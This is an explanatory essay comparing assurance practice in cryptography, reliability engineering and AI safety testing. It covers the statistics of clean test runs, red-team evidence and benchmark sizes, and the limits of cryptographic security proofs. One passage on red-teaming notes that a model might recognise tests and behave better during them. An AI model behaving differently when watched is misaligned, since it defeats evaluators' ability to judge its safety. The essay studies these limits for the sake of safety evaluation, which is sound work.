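# Assurance against adversaries in cryptography, nuclear weapons and high-assurance software, and what it shows about testing AI

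## Why passing tests is said not to establish safety, and the objection from engineering

In engineering, assurance is confidence, justified by stated evidence, that a system has a required property. For example, an inspector gives assurance about a lift by signing a certificate that names the load test and cable measurements supporting it. Engineers often set out the reasoning in a document called an assurance case. According to *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models*, an assurance case contains checkable claims, evidence, and arguments that explain how the evidence supports the claims.

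For most everyday products, much of the evidence of safety comes from tests. Test-based trust means relying on a system because it has passed its tests or run without known failure, as when a tenant steps into a lift because it has carried people for ten years. Specialists in some fields do not accept this as enough. They include cryptographers, who design methods for keeping messages secret and authentic, engineers responsible for nuclear weapons, and developers of high-assurance software, meaning programs whose failure could kill people or expose secrets. Some people concerned with AI safety argue that AI developers should not accept it either. Their critics answer that such a strict standard would rule out ordinary engineering.

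### The testing argument and the objection to it

People who distrust testing argue that finding no flaws in tests cannot establish that an AI system is safe (the "testing argument"). If a system helps a user build a weapon in one conversation, that refutes the claim that it never does so, but a million refusals don't prove the claim, because the next conversation may go differently.

Programmers understood this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can reveal bugs but can never show "their absence". He also knew there were exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on his remark, points out that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input if there are few enough of them. An AI model that accepts several pages of text has far too many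 possible inputs for this.

The security researcher Cormac Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a break-in can show a system is insecure, but no observation can show it is secure, because security concerns the whole future and the break-in may not have happened yet. It follows that nothing can refute the claim that a system is insecure, unless the person making the claim names a period within which it will fail. Herley mentions that he used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those years do not prove the password safe, but no number of further years without a break-in could refute someone who still calls it unsafe. Herley worries that defensive measures then only accumulate, since new information can justify adding a measure but never removing one. The same worry applies to someone who calls an AI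 system unsafe however many tests it passes.

A related objection is that the testing argument proves too much. Engineers and regulators trust bridges, drugs and aircraft largely because of tests. No finite number of tests proves that any of them will never fail, yet hardly anyone thinks this trust is unreasonable. Critics say that if the argument were sound, this trust would be as unreasonable as trusting AI because it passed tests, so the argument must be wrong somewhere.

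Programmers have made much the same complaint against Dijkstra. Ron Jeffries, who advocates building software through constant testing, calls the saying "formally correct, and completely misleading". He argues that inspection and formal proof also fall short of certainty, and that each of these techniques can, at some cost, reduce errors to whatever level the customer wants. Cook (2008), in *complementary validation*, adds that people make mistakes in proofs, so it is more useful to ask how probable an error is than whether one is possible. In security, Alex Gaynor's *The worst truism in information security* objects to classing systems as secure or insecure by whether they have a single flaw. Every system of any size has flaws, so none would count as secure by that definition.

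Certainty would require full verification, meaning a proof that the system as built and used has the required property, with no assumption left unproven. People buy front-door locks without asking for such a proof, which would have to cover the quality of the steel, the carpenter's screws and every tool a burglar might own.

The objection succeeds against the testing argument as it stands. No product is certain to be safe, so uncertainty cannot be what sets AI apart. Clean tests also lower a reasonable estimate of the chance of failure, by an amount that statisticians can calculate under suitable conditions. The argument therefore needs the further premise that something about AI makes a clean test record weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a bridge.

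### Failure by chance and failure by choice

The argument usually proposed for that premise comes from fields that face an adversary, an agent that studies a system and chooses the inputs or conditions most likely to make it fail. One example is a burglar who buys the same model of lock that his victim has and practises on it at home.

A manufacturer can test a lock against weather by spraying it with salt water, freezing it and turning the key many thousands of times. If the samples survive a fair imitation of ten winters, buyers can reasonably expect other locks of the same model to survive ten real ones. A burglar, unlike the weather, searches for the lock's weak point. He may discover that striking a specially cut key makes the pins jump, and then use the trick on any door with that lock. The weather tests gave no warning of this, however many the manufacturer ran, because they covered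 failures that happen by chance, and the burglar causes this one deliberately.

In *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1997) argued that a safe's opening to the correct combination does not show that it will resist a safecracker. Schneier (1999), in *Security in the Real World*, applied this to encryption software. A tester can check that the program scrambles a file and restores it, but this does not show whether anyone else could read the scrambled version. A thousand ordinary users could try the product for a month without finding that out either. Schneier said that experienced attackers who have the source code and design documents do find flaws, and he did such work for a living, but he denied that any test can prove that no flaws remain.

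Schneier's favourite image for the contrast comes from *Programming Satan's Computer*, by the Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham. Murphy's computer suffers from random faults and is named after the law that whatever can go wrong will. Satan's computer is a network under an opponent's control, and its answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". In Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001), reliable software copes with random faults, while secure software has to cope with someone who repeatedly tries to cause the worst failure at the worst time.

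Ordinary use can fail to reveal a serious flaw, as in a case that Anderson and Needham describe. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to keep paying out while its central computers were busy at night, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip and gave the machines the key to check what the customer typed. A tester who tried right and wrong PINs would have found nothing wrong. But the bank had not tied the encrypted PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. He taught the trick to others, and the bank eventually had to move to fully online checking.

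A small design doesn't protect against this either. Anderson and Needham discuss cryptographic protocols, fixed exchanges of about two to five messages by which computers identify each other. A serious flaw in a protocol by Denning and Sacco went unnoticed for twelve years, and a flaw in one that Needham himself had designed with Michael Schroeder went unnoticed for seventeen. To exploit the second flaw, an attacker waits until Alice contacts him in good faith, then relays her messages to Bob and passes for Alice. Nothing goes wrong if everyone follows the rules, so honest use would never have exposed the flaw.

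Defenders of the testing argument reply to the objection that it proves too much by saying that fields facing adversaries already refuse to trust a system just because it passed tests. They conclude that asking AI developers for more than passed tests applies an existing standard and does not change the one for bridges. Cryptographers are explicit about this refusal. They give little weight to a designer's failed attacks on his own cipher because, as Schneier observes in *Schneier's Law*, anyone can create a cipher that he himself cannot break.

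*Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* applies this standard to twelve studies of schemes that derive secret keys from biological data. Several of the studies cited passed randomness tests as a sign of cryptographic strength. The auditors rejected the inference because output can look random even when an attacker can reproduce the key. The digits of pi, for example, look random, but anyone can compute them. Of 24 security claims, the auditors rated 14 unsupported, 10 partly supported and none fully supported. They were rating the reasoning behind the claims, and most of the studies never specified what an attacker was assumed to know or be able to do.

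### Yudkowsky's two kinds of caution

Much of the comparison between computer security and AI goes back to *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In the dialogue, Amber, a philanthropist, asks Coral, a security professional, the engineer's question: if programmers already have to stop their systems from crashing, why should security be different?

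Coral answers that a program can have an enormous number of bad inputs and random testing can still miss them all. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, that is only about one input in 10²³⁰⁰. A computer that tried a billion random inputs every second would be very unlikely to find one before the end of the universe, but an adversary who understands the program may be able to construct one directly.

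Yudkowsky then separates two kinds of caution. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking each one. Security mindset also guards against mistakes in the defender's assumptions. He takes the second term from Schneier, but the division is his own. Coral's example is a computer that has to check passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will read the password file, so he hides it in a protected part of the disk, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. He could hide seven keys in seven places, but an attacker who can read the disk directly would probably get all seven the same way. The better design is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that the computer can calculate from the password but cannot feasibly turn back into it. The system can still check what a user types, and its safety no longer depends on nobody being able to read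 the file.

Coral wants a "safety-story", an explanation of why the system is secure that rests on few assumptions, each stated clearly enough that a reader can see how it might be false. "Nobody can guess the password" does not qualify, because it merely asserts that the attacker fails. She would replace it with the factual statements that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which for a randomly chosen password means about 2⁵⁰ equally likely possibilities, and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. If both are true, the chance of a correct guess is below one in a thousand. The limit on guesses also needs support, for instance that the system accepts only one attempt per second on each connection and that no attacker can keep up 300,000 connections for as long as a month.

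A list of passed tests has the same weakness as ordinary paranoia, because it covers only the failures the testers imagined. Yudkowsky applies this point to AI by describing a conversation about a system that might improve itself overnight while nobody was watching. The other person thought such rapid improvement unlikely, but Yudkowsky replied that the design should not depend on that guess. He said the system should measure its own improvement and suspend itself beyond a set amount until a programmer has checked the results, so that it stays safe whether the improvement takes a year or a millisecond.

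The dialogue is an argument from examples, and readers have disputed parts of it. In a comment on Yudkowsky's text, John Maxwell, who had recently taken a course in computer security, suspected that the two kinds of caution lie on a continuum. He also thought that most insecure software comes from organisations that lack even ordinary paranoia, citing a former employer that suffered a serious data breach and then neglected a basic step to prevent another. If he is right, simple diligence would prevent many failures without any deeper insight. A clean test record would still not show that a system is safe from a capable attacker, but ordinary paranoia would be more valuable than Coral allows.

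The comparison also has a limit. A lock maker cannot stop burglars from wanting to get in, but an AI developer builds the agent whose conduct is in doubt, and if the work has gone right, that agent is not an adversary. A cryptographer assumes there is an adversary, whereas an AI developer has to find out whether there is one. This takes a similar kind of scrutiny, a search for unexpected ways in which the system might pursue its goals.

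The strength of the reply from adversarial fields therefore depends partly on whether their refusal to rely on tests requires an adversary. MIRI's dialogue suggests that it may not, since Coral says the adversary matters less than the "optimization", any systematic pressure that pushes a system into rare states. If engineers also refuse to trust a system because of its test results when nobody is attacking it, an AI's good intentions would not settle whether passing tests shows that it is safe.

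It also depends on whether these fields have full verification themselves. Schneier wrote in 1997 that no one can guarantee complete security, and two years later that when a system has a valid security proof, he attacks the proof's assumptions rather than its logic. If cryptographers, weapons engineers and the builders of high-assurance software also work without full verification, their practice is no precedent for demanding it of AI, though it might be a precedent for demanding whatever evidence they accept instead.

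## What a clean test record shows, and how an adversary changes it

Statisticians can use a clean test record to estimate an upper limit on a system's failure rate if two conditions hold. The trials must be independent, so that the result of one does not affect another, and the testers must choose inputs in the same proportions as real use produces them. If a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would give such a run less than a 5 percent chance, so the highest p they allow makes (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05. For small p, this limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n clean trials, they can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

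Doctors use this rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* reminded surgeons, some of whom claimed to have had no deaths in their operations, that a complication can be a risk even if it has not happened yet. A surgeon who has operated 100 times without a death has shown only that the death rate is probably below 3 percent. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the same calculation when a side effect does not appear in trials. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. People reasonably trust drugs on the strength of tests partly because a trial supports a claim about frequency, and a doctor can weigh a risk of 1 in 1,000 against the good the drug does.

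Stronger claims need more trials. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. Showing that it is below one in a billion, roughly what American weapons designers must promise about accidental nuclear detonation, takes about three billion.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft engineers met this limit when they began to let computers control flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run, on average, for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten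 copies.

They also examined two ways to reduce the testing needed. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

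Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But people tend to make mistakes in the same places. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testers also can't easily check for independence in very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli described versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run them for a century, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly assume independence, which would put their estimate of the risk hundreds of times too low.

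These results concern systems that make many decisions a second, as most flight computers do. If a system receives only one input a month and a tester can try each input in a tenth of a second, the test would take 16 days by Butler and Finelli's formula.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the observer should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to the program lasting another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more and about a 9 percent chance of lasting 10,000 more. The observer would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion.

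An observer who already had good reason to trust the program could manage with less testing. But in one of their examples, the program must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, and the testers have only a thousand hours. The observer then has to believe the claim almost fully before testing starts, so nearly all the confidence has to come from something other than the tests.

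One possible source is the track record of the method used to write the program. If ten earlier projects all succeeded and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of success, which is far too low for a flight computer. Bridge builders have a better source, because they can load a span with more weight than it will ever carry. If it holds, it will very probably hold under lighter loads too. Software can seldom be tested this way, because it fails on particular combinations of events, and a program that handles a heavy workload may still fail on one odd input during a light one. An engineer therefore learns less from a clean test of a program than from a clean test of a bridge, even when nobody is attacking either.

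The authorities who certify airliners accepted that they could not measure software failure rates this low. Their guidelines asked manufacturers for good practice and documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini thought fell far short of the assurance needed. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they looked back and found their basic message still valid. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but an engineer has to trust the simulator and the program that marks the answers right or wrong. They also said they had not set a fixed limit on what tests can establish, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

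### Inputs that an attacker chooses

All these calculations assume that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that reliability in one setting does not carry over to another, noting that operating systems are much more reliable at some sites than at others. An attacker changes the setting more than any new customer would, because he sends inputs that honest users never send, such as the altered bank card in Anderson and Needham's case.

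Imagine an electronic door lock that opens to a secret 64-bit number, which a programmer put in for maintenance and forgot to remove. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ 64-bit numbers. If testers try a billion of them at random, their chance of hitting the secret one is about 5 in 10¹¹. They will almost certainly report a clean record and conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than three numbers in a billion open the door. This is true, since only one number does. But a burglar who can read the lock's program may find that number and open the door at the first attempt.

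The failure rate measures how often the door will open by accident. To judge the risk of burglary, the owner needs to know how much work it would take someone to find the number. The clean record does set a minimum for a burglar who can only guess at random. If fewer than 3/n of the numbers work, he will need more than n/3 guesses on average. After a billion clean tests, that minimum is about 330 million guesses, which a computer making a million a second would finish in under six minutes. The testers can therefore promise only that a burglar who knows nothing about the program will have to do about a third as much work as they did, and they can't promise any minimum for one who has read it.

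Researchers have tried to measure security much as engineers measure reliability. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) treated a break-in as the counterpart of a failure and proposed measures such as the rate of break-ins. Two later experiments by Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) examined the problems of measuring attackers' effort and reward. One difficulty is that the effort needed can fall suddenly, because an attacker who spends months finding a way in may publish it, and the next attacker may then need only a few seconds.

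### Red teams and penetration tests

A defender can also hire people to behave like attackers. In a penetration test, they try to break into a computer system with its owner's permission. A red team plays the adversary more generally, and for an AI model it looks for prompts that produce harmful answers. Such testers would ask for the door lock's program and search it for secret codes, rather than try a billion random numbers.

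How much the testers' failure shows depends on how their skill, time and access compare with the real attacker's. If two novices spend an afternoon on the lock without seeing its program and fail to open it, that is little evidence that it would stop a professional who has bought the same model and has a year to take it apart. Failure by a strong team with full access is much better evidence, but it doesn't give certainty, since cryptographers have broken ciphers that other experts had studied for years.

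Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July preprint from APIsec Research Labs, shows how to quantify this. The calculation needs two rates: how often a red team would succeed against a dangerous model, and how often it would succeed against an acceptable one. If the team breaks nine dangerous models in ten but only one acceptable model in ten, a failed attempt is nine times as likely with an acceptable model, so it cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. If instead the team breaks 90 percent of dangerous models and 85 percent of acceptable ones, a failed attempt cuts the odds only to two thirds of what they were, and five in a row lower the odds less than one failure by the first team. Failed attempts by a red team that can break almost any model therefore do little to distinguish dangerous models from acceptable ones.

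If an expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the previous answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, because the prompts depend on each other. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random starting point.

To estimate the first rate, the developer can have the team test a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. A good score on this exercise shows that the team can find a danger somebody already knew about, but not that it would find one known only to a more skilled attacker. The score will also overestimate the rate if the model being judged recognises tests and behaves better during them.

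### How rare a harm a benchmark can detect

Many AI safety tests use a benchmark, a fixed list of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given a fixed testing budget. The most reassuring result a benchmark can give is a clean run, with no harmful answers.

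Kaur's main calculation compares a model that gives harmful answers to a fraction p of prompts with one that does so half as often. A clean run on n prompts multiplies the odds that the model is the worse one by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

At a harm rate of 1 percent, 138 clean prompts halve the odds and 458 cut them to a tenth. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the same reductions take 13,862 and 46,049 prompts.

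Since nobody can afford unlimited prompts, some harms are too rare for any affordable clean run to provide the evidence wanted. Kaur puts the boundary at about

p = −ln τ / (N(1 − r)),

where N is the largest affordable number of prompts, τ is the fraction to which the odds must fall, and r is the better model's harm rate divided by the worse model's. If a laboratory can afford 100,000 prompts and wants to halve the odds between two models whose harm rates differ by a factor of two, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. That may sound negligible, but a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about 140 harmful ones daily at that rate, if each conversation carried the same risk as a test prompt.

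Kaur audited eight existing test suites, and none had an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new model had halved a harm rate of 1 percent. The chance ranged from 14.9 percent for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3 percent for a version of SafetyBench with 2,100. Reaching 80 percent would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. Checking a single model against a limit is easier. A model with a harm rate of 1 percent has less than a 5 percent chance of a clean run on 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites are longer than that. But on AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 prompts, a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a clean run 59 percent of the time.

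Kaur concludes that critics go too far when they call safety benchmarks worthless, because a clean run is good evidence against frequent harms. At a harm rate of 1 percent, Kaur finds that a clean run on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a run with one harmful answer. The worse of the two models being compared would be expected to give about five harmful answers and the better one between two and three, so a single harmful answer also suggests the better model, but less strongly. A clean run is almost no evidence about whether the model can ever produce the harmful answer, whereas one confirmed example proves that it can.

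The figures depend on several assumptions. Kaur assumed the harm rates, using published estimates, and treated the prompts as roughly independent. But benchmark writers often make many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. If each template has 25 variants and the answers within a group are only slightly correlated (0.1), 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. The limit of 100,000 prompts is also a choice, and a laboratory that could run ten million independent prompts would lower the boundary a hundredfold. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and test whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam, so the percentages compare the sizes of the suites rather than their quality.

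The 3/n rule assumes that test inputs resemble real ones, and this is the assumption that matters most for an adversary. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real users, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the users' questions. A clean run on the benchmark sets no limit on the harm rate in use unless there is some reason to think the two kinds of prompt are alike. But the users in this sample were mostly making ordinary requests, so the benchmarks might still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. For harms rarer than the boundary, Kaur recommends that laboratories stop looking for larger benchmarks and state what other evidence they are relying on.

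## Security proofs by reduction in cryptography

Passing tests doesn't show that a cryptographic scheme is secure, because an attacker can choose inputs the tests didn't cover. Cryptographers mainly rely instead on reductions, which prove that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a specific mathematical problem. The scheme therefore can't be broken unless someone can solve that problem.

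For most of history, cryptographers' only evidence that a cipher was secure was that attempts to break it had failed. According to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022), Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) called the Vigenère cipher "unbreakable" in 1868, after mathematicians had tried for more than three centuries to break it. Friedrich Kasiski, a German infantry officer, had broken it five years earlier, but few people had noticed his book.

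### Security as a game

To prove that nobody can break a scheme, cryptographers first have to define a break. They do this by describing a game between an attacker and a referee who holds the secret key. In the standard game for encryption, the attacker may ask the referee to encrypt any messages he likes. He then submits two messages of equal length, say "attack at dawn" and "hold the ridge". The referee tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it and returns the ciphertext. The attacker may ask for more encryptions before he guesses which message was encrypted.

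Someone who guesses at random wins half the time, so cryptographers measure an attacker's advantage, which is how much the attacker's chance of winning exceeds one half. They call the scheme secure if every attacker with a feasible amount of computing time has an advantage too small to matter.

The rules deliberately favour the attacker. A real eavesdropper rarely gets to choose what his victim encrypts, and he wants to read unknown messages, which is harder than telling two known ones apart. An attacker who fails at the easier task will also fail at the harder one. Under these rules, a scheme that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext is insecure, because the attacker can ask for encryptions of both messages in advance, compare them with the referee's answer and win every time. A secure scheme therefore has to add something new, usually a random number, to each encryption.

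The rules limit what the attacker may ask for and how long he may compute, but not how he computes. A proof about the game therefore covers attacks that nobody has imagined yet.

### The one-time pad

The one-time pad is secure even against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. The sender and receiver share a random string of bits, called a pad, that is as long as the message and is never reused. The sender flips each bit of the message where the pad has a 1 and leaves it alone where the pad has a 0. An eavesdropper who intercepts the resulting ciphertext learns only the message's length, because every message of that length would produce the same ciphertext under exactly one pad, and all pads are equally likely. Claude Shannon's proof of this, published in 1949, needs no hardness assumption, which is an unproven belief that a mathematical problem cannot be solved with feasible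 effort.

Shannon also proved that any scheme this secret needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. To send a five-gigabyte film, two people must first exchange five gigabytes of random bits by some other safe route, such as a courier. They must also destroy each pad after use. Soviet agencies reused some pads in the 1940s, and American codebreakers read part of the traffic. The pad also doesn't prevent tampering. An attacker who knows where the amount appears in a payment order can flip bits there and change the sum without being able to read it.

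### A reduction, step by step

Most encryption avoids this problem by computing the pad from a short key. One way is to use a pseudorandom function, a formula F that takes a secret key k and an input r and produces a block of bits. The hardness assumption is that nobody without the key can feasibly tell these blocks from random ones. To encrypt a 128-bit message, the sender picks a random 128-bit number r, computes F(k, r), uses the result as a pad, and sends r along with the ciphertext. The receiver knows k, so he can compute the same pad and remove it.

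Suppose that Eve has a program that wins the encryption game with probability ½ + ε when it asks for q encryptions. Dan has a different task. He has a sealed box that contains either F with a random secret key or a truly random function, which answers every new input with fresh coin tosses. He may send the box inputs, and he has to say which of the two it contains. Dan can use Eve's program like this:

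1. He starts the program and plays the referee, although he has no key.
2. When the program asks for an encryption, he picks a random r, sends it to the box, uses the answer as the pad, and returns r with the ciphertext.
3. When the program submits its two messages, he tosses a coin and encrypts one of them in the same way.
4. If the program guesses the coin correctly, he says that the box contains F. Otherwise he says that it contains a random function.

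If the box contains F, Eve's program sees exactly what it would see in the real game, so it guesses correctly with probability ½ + ε, and Dan says "F" that often. If the box contains a random function, the program faces a true one-time pad and can only guess, unless the r that Dan picked in step 3 also came up for another message. The chance of that is at most q/2¹²⁸. Dan's advantage against F is the difference between how often he says "F" in the two cases, which is at least ε − q/2¹²⁸. Therefore

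ε ≤ (Dan's advantage against F) + q/2¹²⁸.

After a billion messages, the last term is about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹. If Eve's advantage were one in a thousand, Dan could tell F from a random function with practically the same advantage and in about the same time, which contradicts the assumption about F. Dan doesn't need to know how Eve's program works, so the same four steps would also turn a way of breaking the scheme that nobody has invented yet into an attack on F.

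### What a loose proof costs

Reductions in general lead to a bound of the form

advantage against the scheme ≤ L × advantage against the problem,

sometimes with a small extra term, as above. L is the loss factor. In Dan's case it is 1, and cryptographers call such a proof tight. Many proofs are much looser, often because the person in Dan's position has to guess in advance which of many users or messages the attacker will go for, and gains nothing if he guesses wrong. With 2⁴⁰ possible targets, or about a trillion, he guesses right once in 2⁴⁰ attempts, so L is 2⁴⁰.

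Suppose the problem has 128-bit security, meaning that someone who computes for T steps has an advantage of at most T/2¹²⁸. If the reduction loses a factor of 2⁴⁰, the proof shows only that an attacker on the scheme has an advantage of at most T/2⁸⁸, so it guarantees 88 bits of security. A machine that takes a billion billion steps a second would need about ten trillion years for 2¹²⁸ steps, but only about ten years for 2⁸⁸.

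A loose proof leaves open whether a ten-year attack exists, and sometimes one does. For example, if a trillion people encrypt the same known message, each with a different 128-bit key, an attacker who needs only one of the keys can try keys at random, compare each result with all trillion ciphertexts, and expect a match after about 2⁸⁸ tries. To get a 128-bit guarantee from a proof this loose, a designer has to start from a problem with 168-bit security, which usually means longer keys and slower computation. But designers often choose key sizes as if the proof were tight.

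### The unproven assumption

A reduction moves doubt from the scheme to the problem it relies on, but does not remove the doubt. Quanta Magazine reported in 2022 that nobody had proved any function in use to be one-way, meaning easy to compute but hard to reverse, or even that one-way functions exist. Without them, nearly all encryption with short keys would be breakable in principle. The cryptographers Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass showed that one-way functions exist if and only if a certain problem about telling random strings from patterned ones is hard. Researchers could therefore settle whether one-way functions exist by determining whether that problem is hard, but nobody has done so.

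Even a proof that P differs from NP, which nobody has found, would not be enough to prove encryption schemes secure. P contains the problems that computers can solve efficiently, and NP those whose solutions they can check efficiently. If the two differ, every efficient method fails on some cases of some NP problem, but those cases might be rare. Cryptographers need a problem that is hard for almost every randomly chosen key, because a cipher with only one strong key in a million would be useless. Factoring large numbers, which must be hard for RSA encryption to be secure, could also turn out to be easy even if P differs from NP.

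Experts sometimes have to revise beliefs about hardness that they have held for decades. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which is roughly the conjecture that some problems cannot be solved much faster than by trying nearly every answer. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* reported that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis about 25 years ago, were helping to organise an independent review of the claims. In the French version of the interview, AFP's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?*, Impagliazzo said that the result does not threaten computer security but that work building on it might force people to strengthen their encryption.

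### Idealised hash functions

Many proofs also replace part of the real scheme with something simpler. A hash function is a public formula that condenses data into a short, random-looking value. In 1993, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed treating it in proofs as a random oracle, and cryptographers have often done so since. A random oracle is a box that returns fresh random bits for each new input, and everyone, including the attacker, has to use it to get hash values.

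Unlike a random oracle, a real hash function is a short program that anyone can read. In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi used this difference to construct schemes that are provably secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Roughly, their signature scheme works normally unless someone submits a program that predicts the hash function's answers, and then it reveals the secret key. An attacker can do this with a real hash function by submitting the function's own code, whereas no short program can predict a random oracle.

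Nobody would deploy a scheme like that, and for a long time the known failures were all contrived. In 2025, however, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov used the same gap to make a popular type of proof system accept false results. These systems let one computer check that another has done a calculation correctly.

### Mistaken proofs and attacks outside the model

Cryptographers can also get a proof wrong. In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP, a way of padding messages before encrypting them with RSA or a similar function, and it became part of internet standards. Other cryptographers took Bellare and Rogaway's proof to cover a stricter game, in which the attacker may also ask the referee to decrypt any ciphertext except the one he has to identify. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in this argument, which assumed that anyone who produces a valid ciphertext must already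 know the message inside. An attacker may be able to alter the referee's ciphertext, ask for the altered version to be decrypted, and work out the original message from the result. Shoup showed that for this reason no proof of the usual kind could cover every function similar to RSA.

In the same year, Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues proved that OAEP is secure with RSA itself, though with a looser reduction. The new proof covered the deployed scheme, which people had trusted for seven years on the basis of an argument that did not work. *Critical perspectives on provable security*, a review by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, lists OAEP first in its table of major security proofs with fallacies.

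Rogaway published OCB2, a method of encrypting messages and detecting tampering, in 2004 with a security proof, and it became an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker who obtains the encryption of one suitable message can, with almost no computation, forge another that the receiver will accept as genuine. Other cryptographers soon extended the attack to reading messages. The proof relied on a general theorem about using a cipher in two different ways. The theorem holds only if the two uses never share the same settings, and OCB2 broke this condition in how it handled a message's last block. The theorem was correct and the underlying cipher was sound, but nobody reported for fourteen years that the theorem did not apply to OCB2.

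Even a correct proof covers only the attacks that its game allows. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved the security of the method that SSL used to combine encryption and authentication in web and email connections. His model left out the padding that fills up the last block of a message. Two years later, Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues exploited that padding. Servers stopped at once if the padding was incorrect but otherwise went on to check the message's authenticity, which took slightly longer. The attackers could recover an email password in less than an hour by sending altered messages and timing the replies. In *Another Look at Security Definitions*, Koblitz and Menezes (2011) found that even elegant definitions leave out many types of attack and that cryptographers were often unsure which definition was right.

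### The dispute over "provable security"

Koblitz and Menezes had been making a broader complaint for years. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they examined several typical results and found that some of the formal conclusions agreed with common sense, but that there were convincing informal reasons to reject others. They argued that the mathematician's habit of stating and proving theorems is "often of limited relevance" to cryptography and frequently produces misleading papers.

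In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) had already answered an earlier version of their article. He called its claims "utterly wrong" and accused the two of misunderstanding 25 years of theoretical research. His epigraph was an engineer's remark that one can build a cabin without foundations, but not a building that lasts. When Koblitz repeated the criticism in a mathematicians' journal in 2007, several computer scientists objected. One reply, *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography*, took its title from an American term for a political smear. In *My take on the Koblitz affair*, Aaronson (2007) joked that mathematicians were at last showing computer scientists the contempt they used to reserve for physicists, and recommended a calmer paper by Ivan Damgård to readers who wanted to understand the issue.

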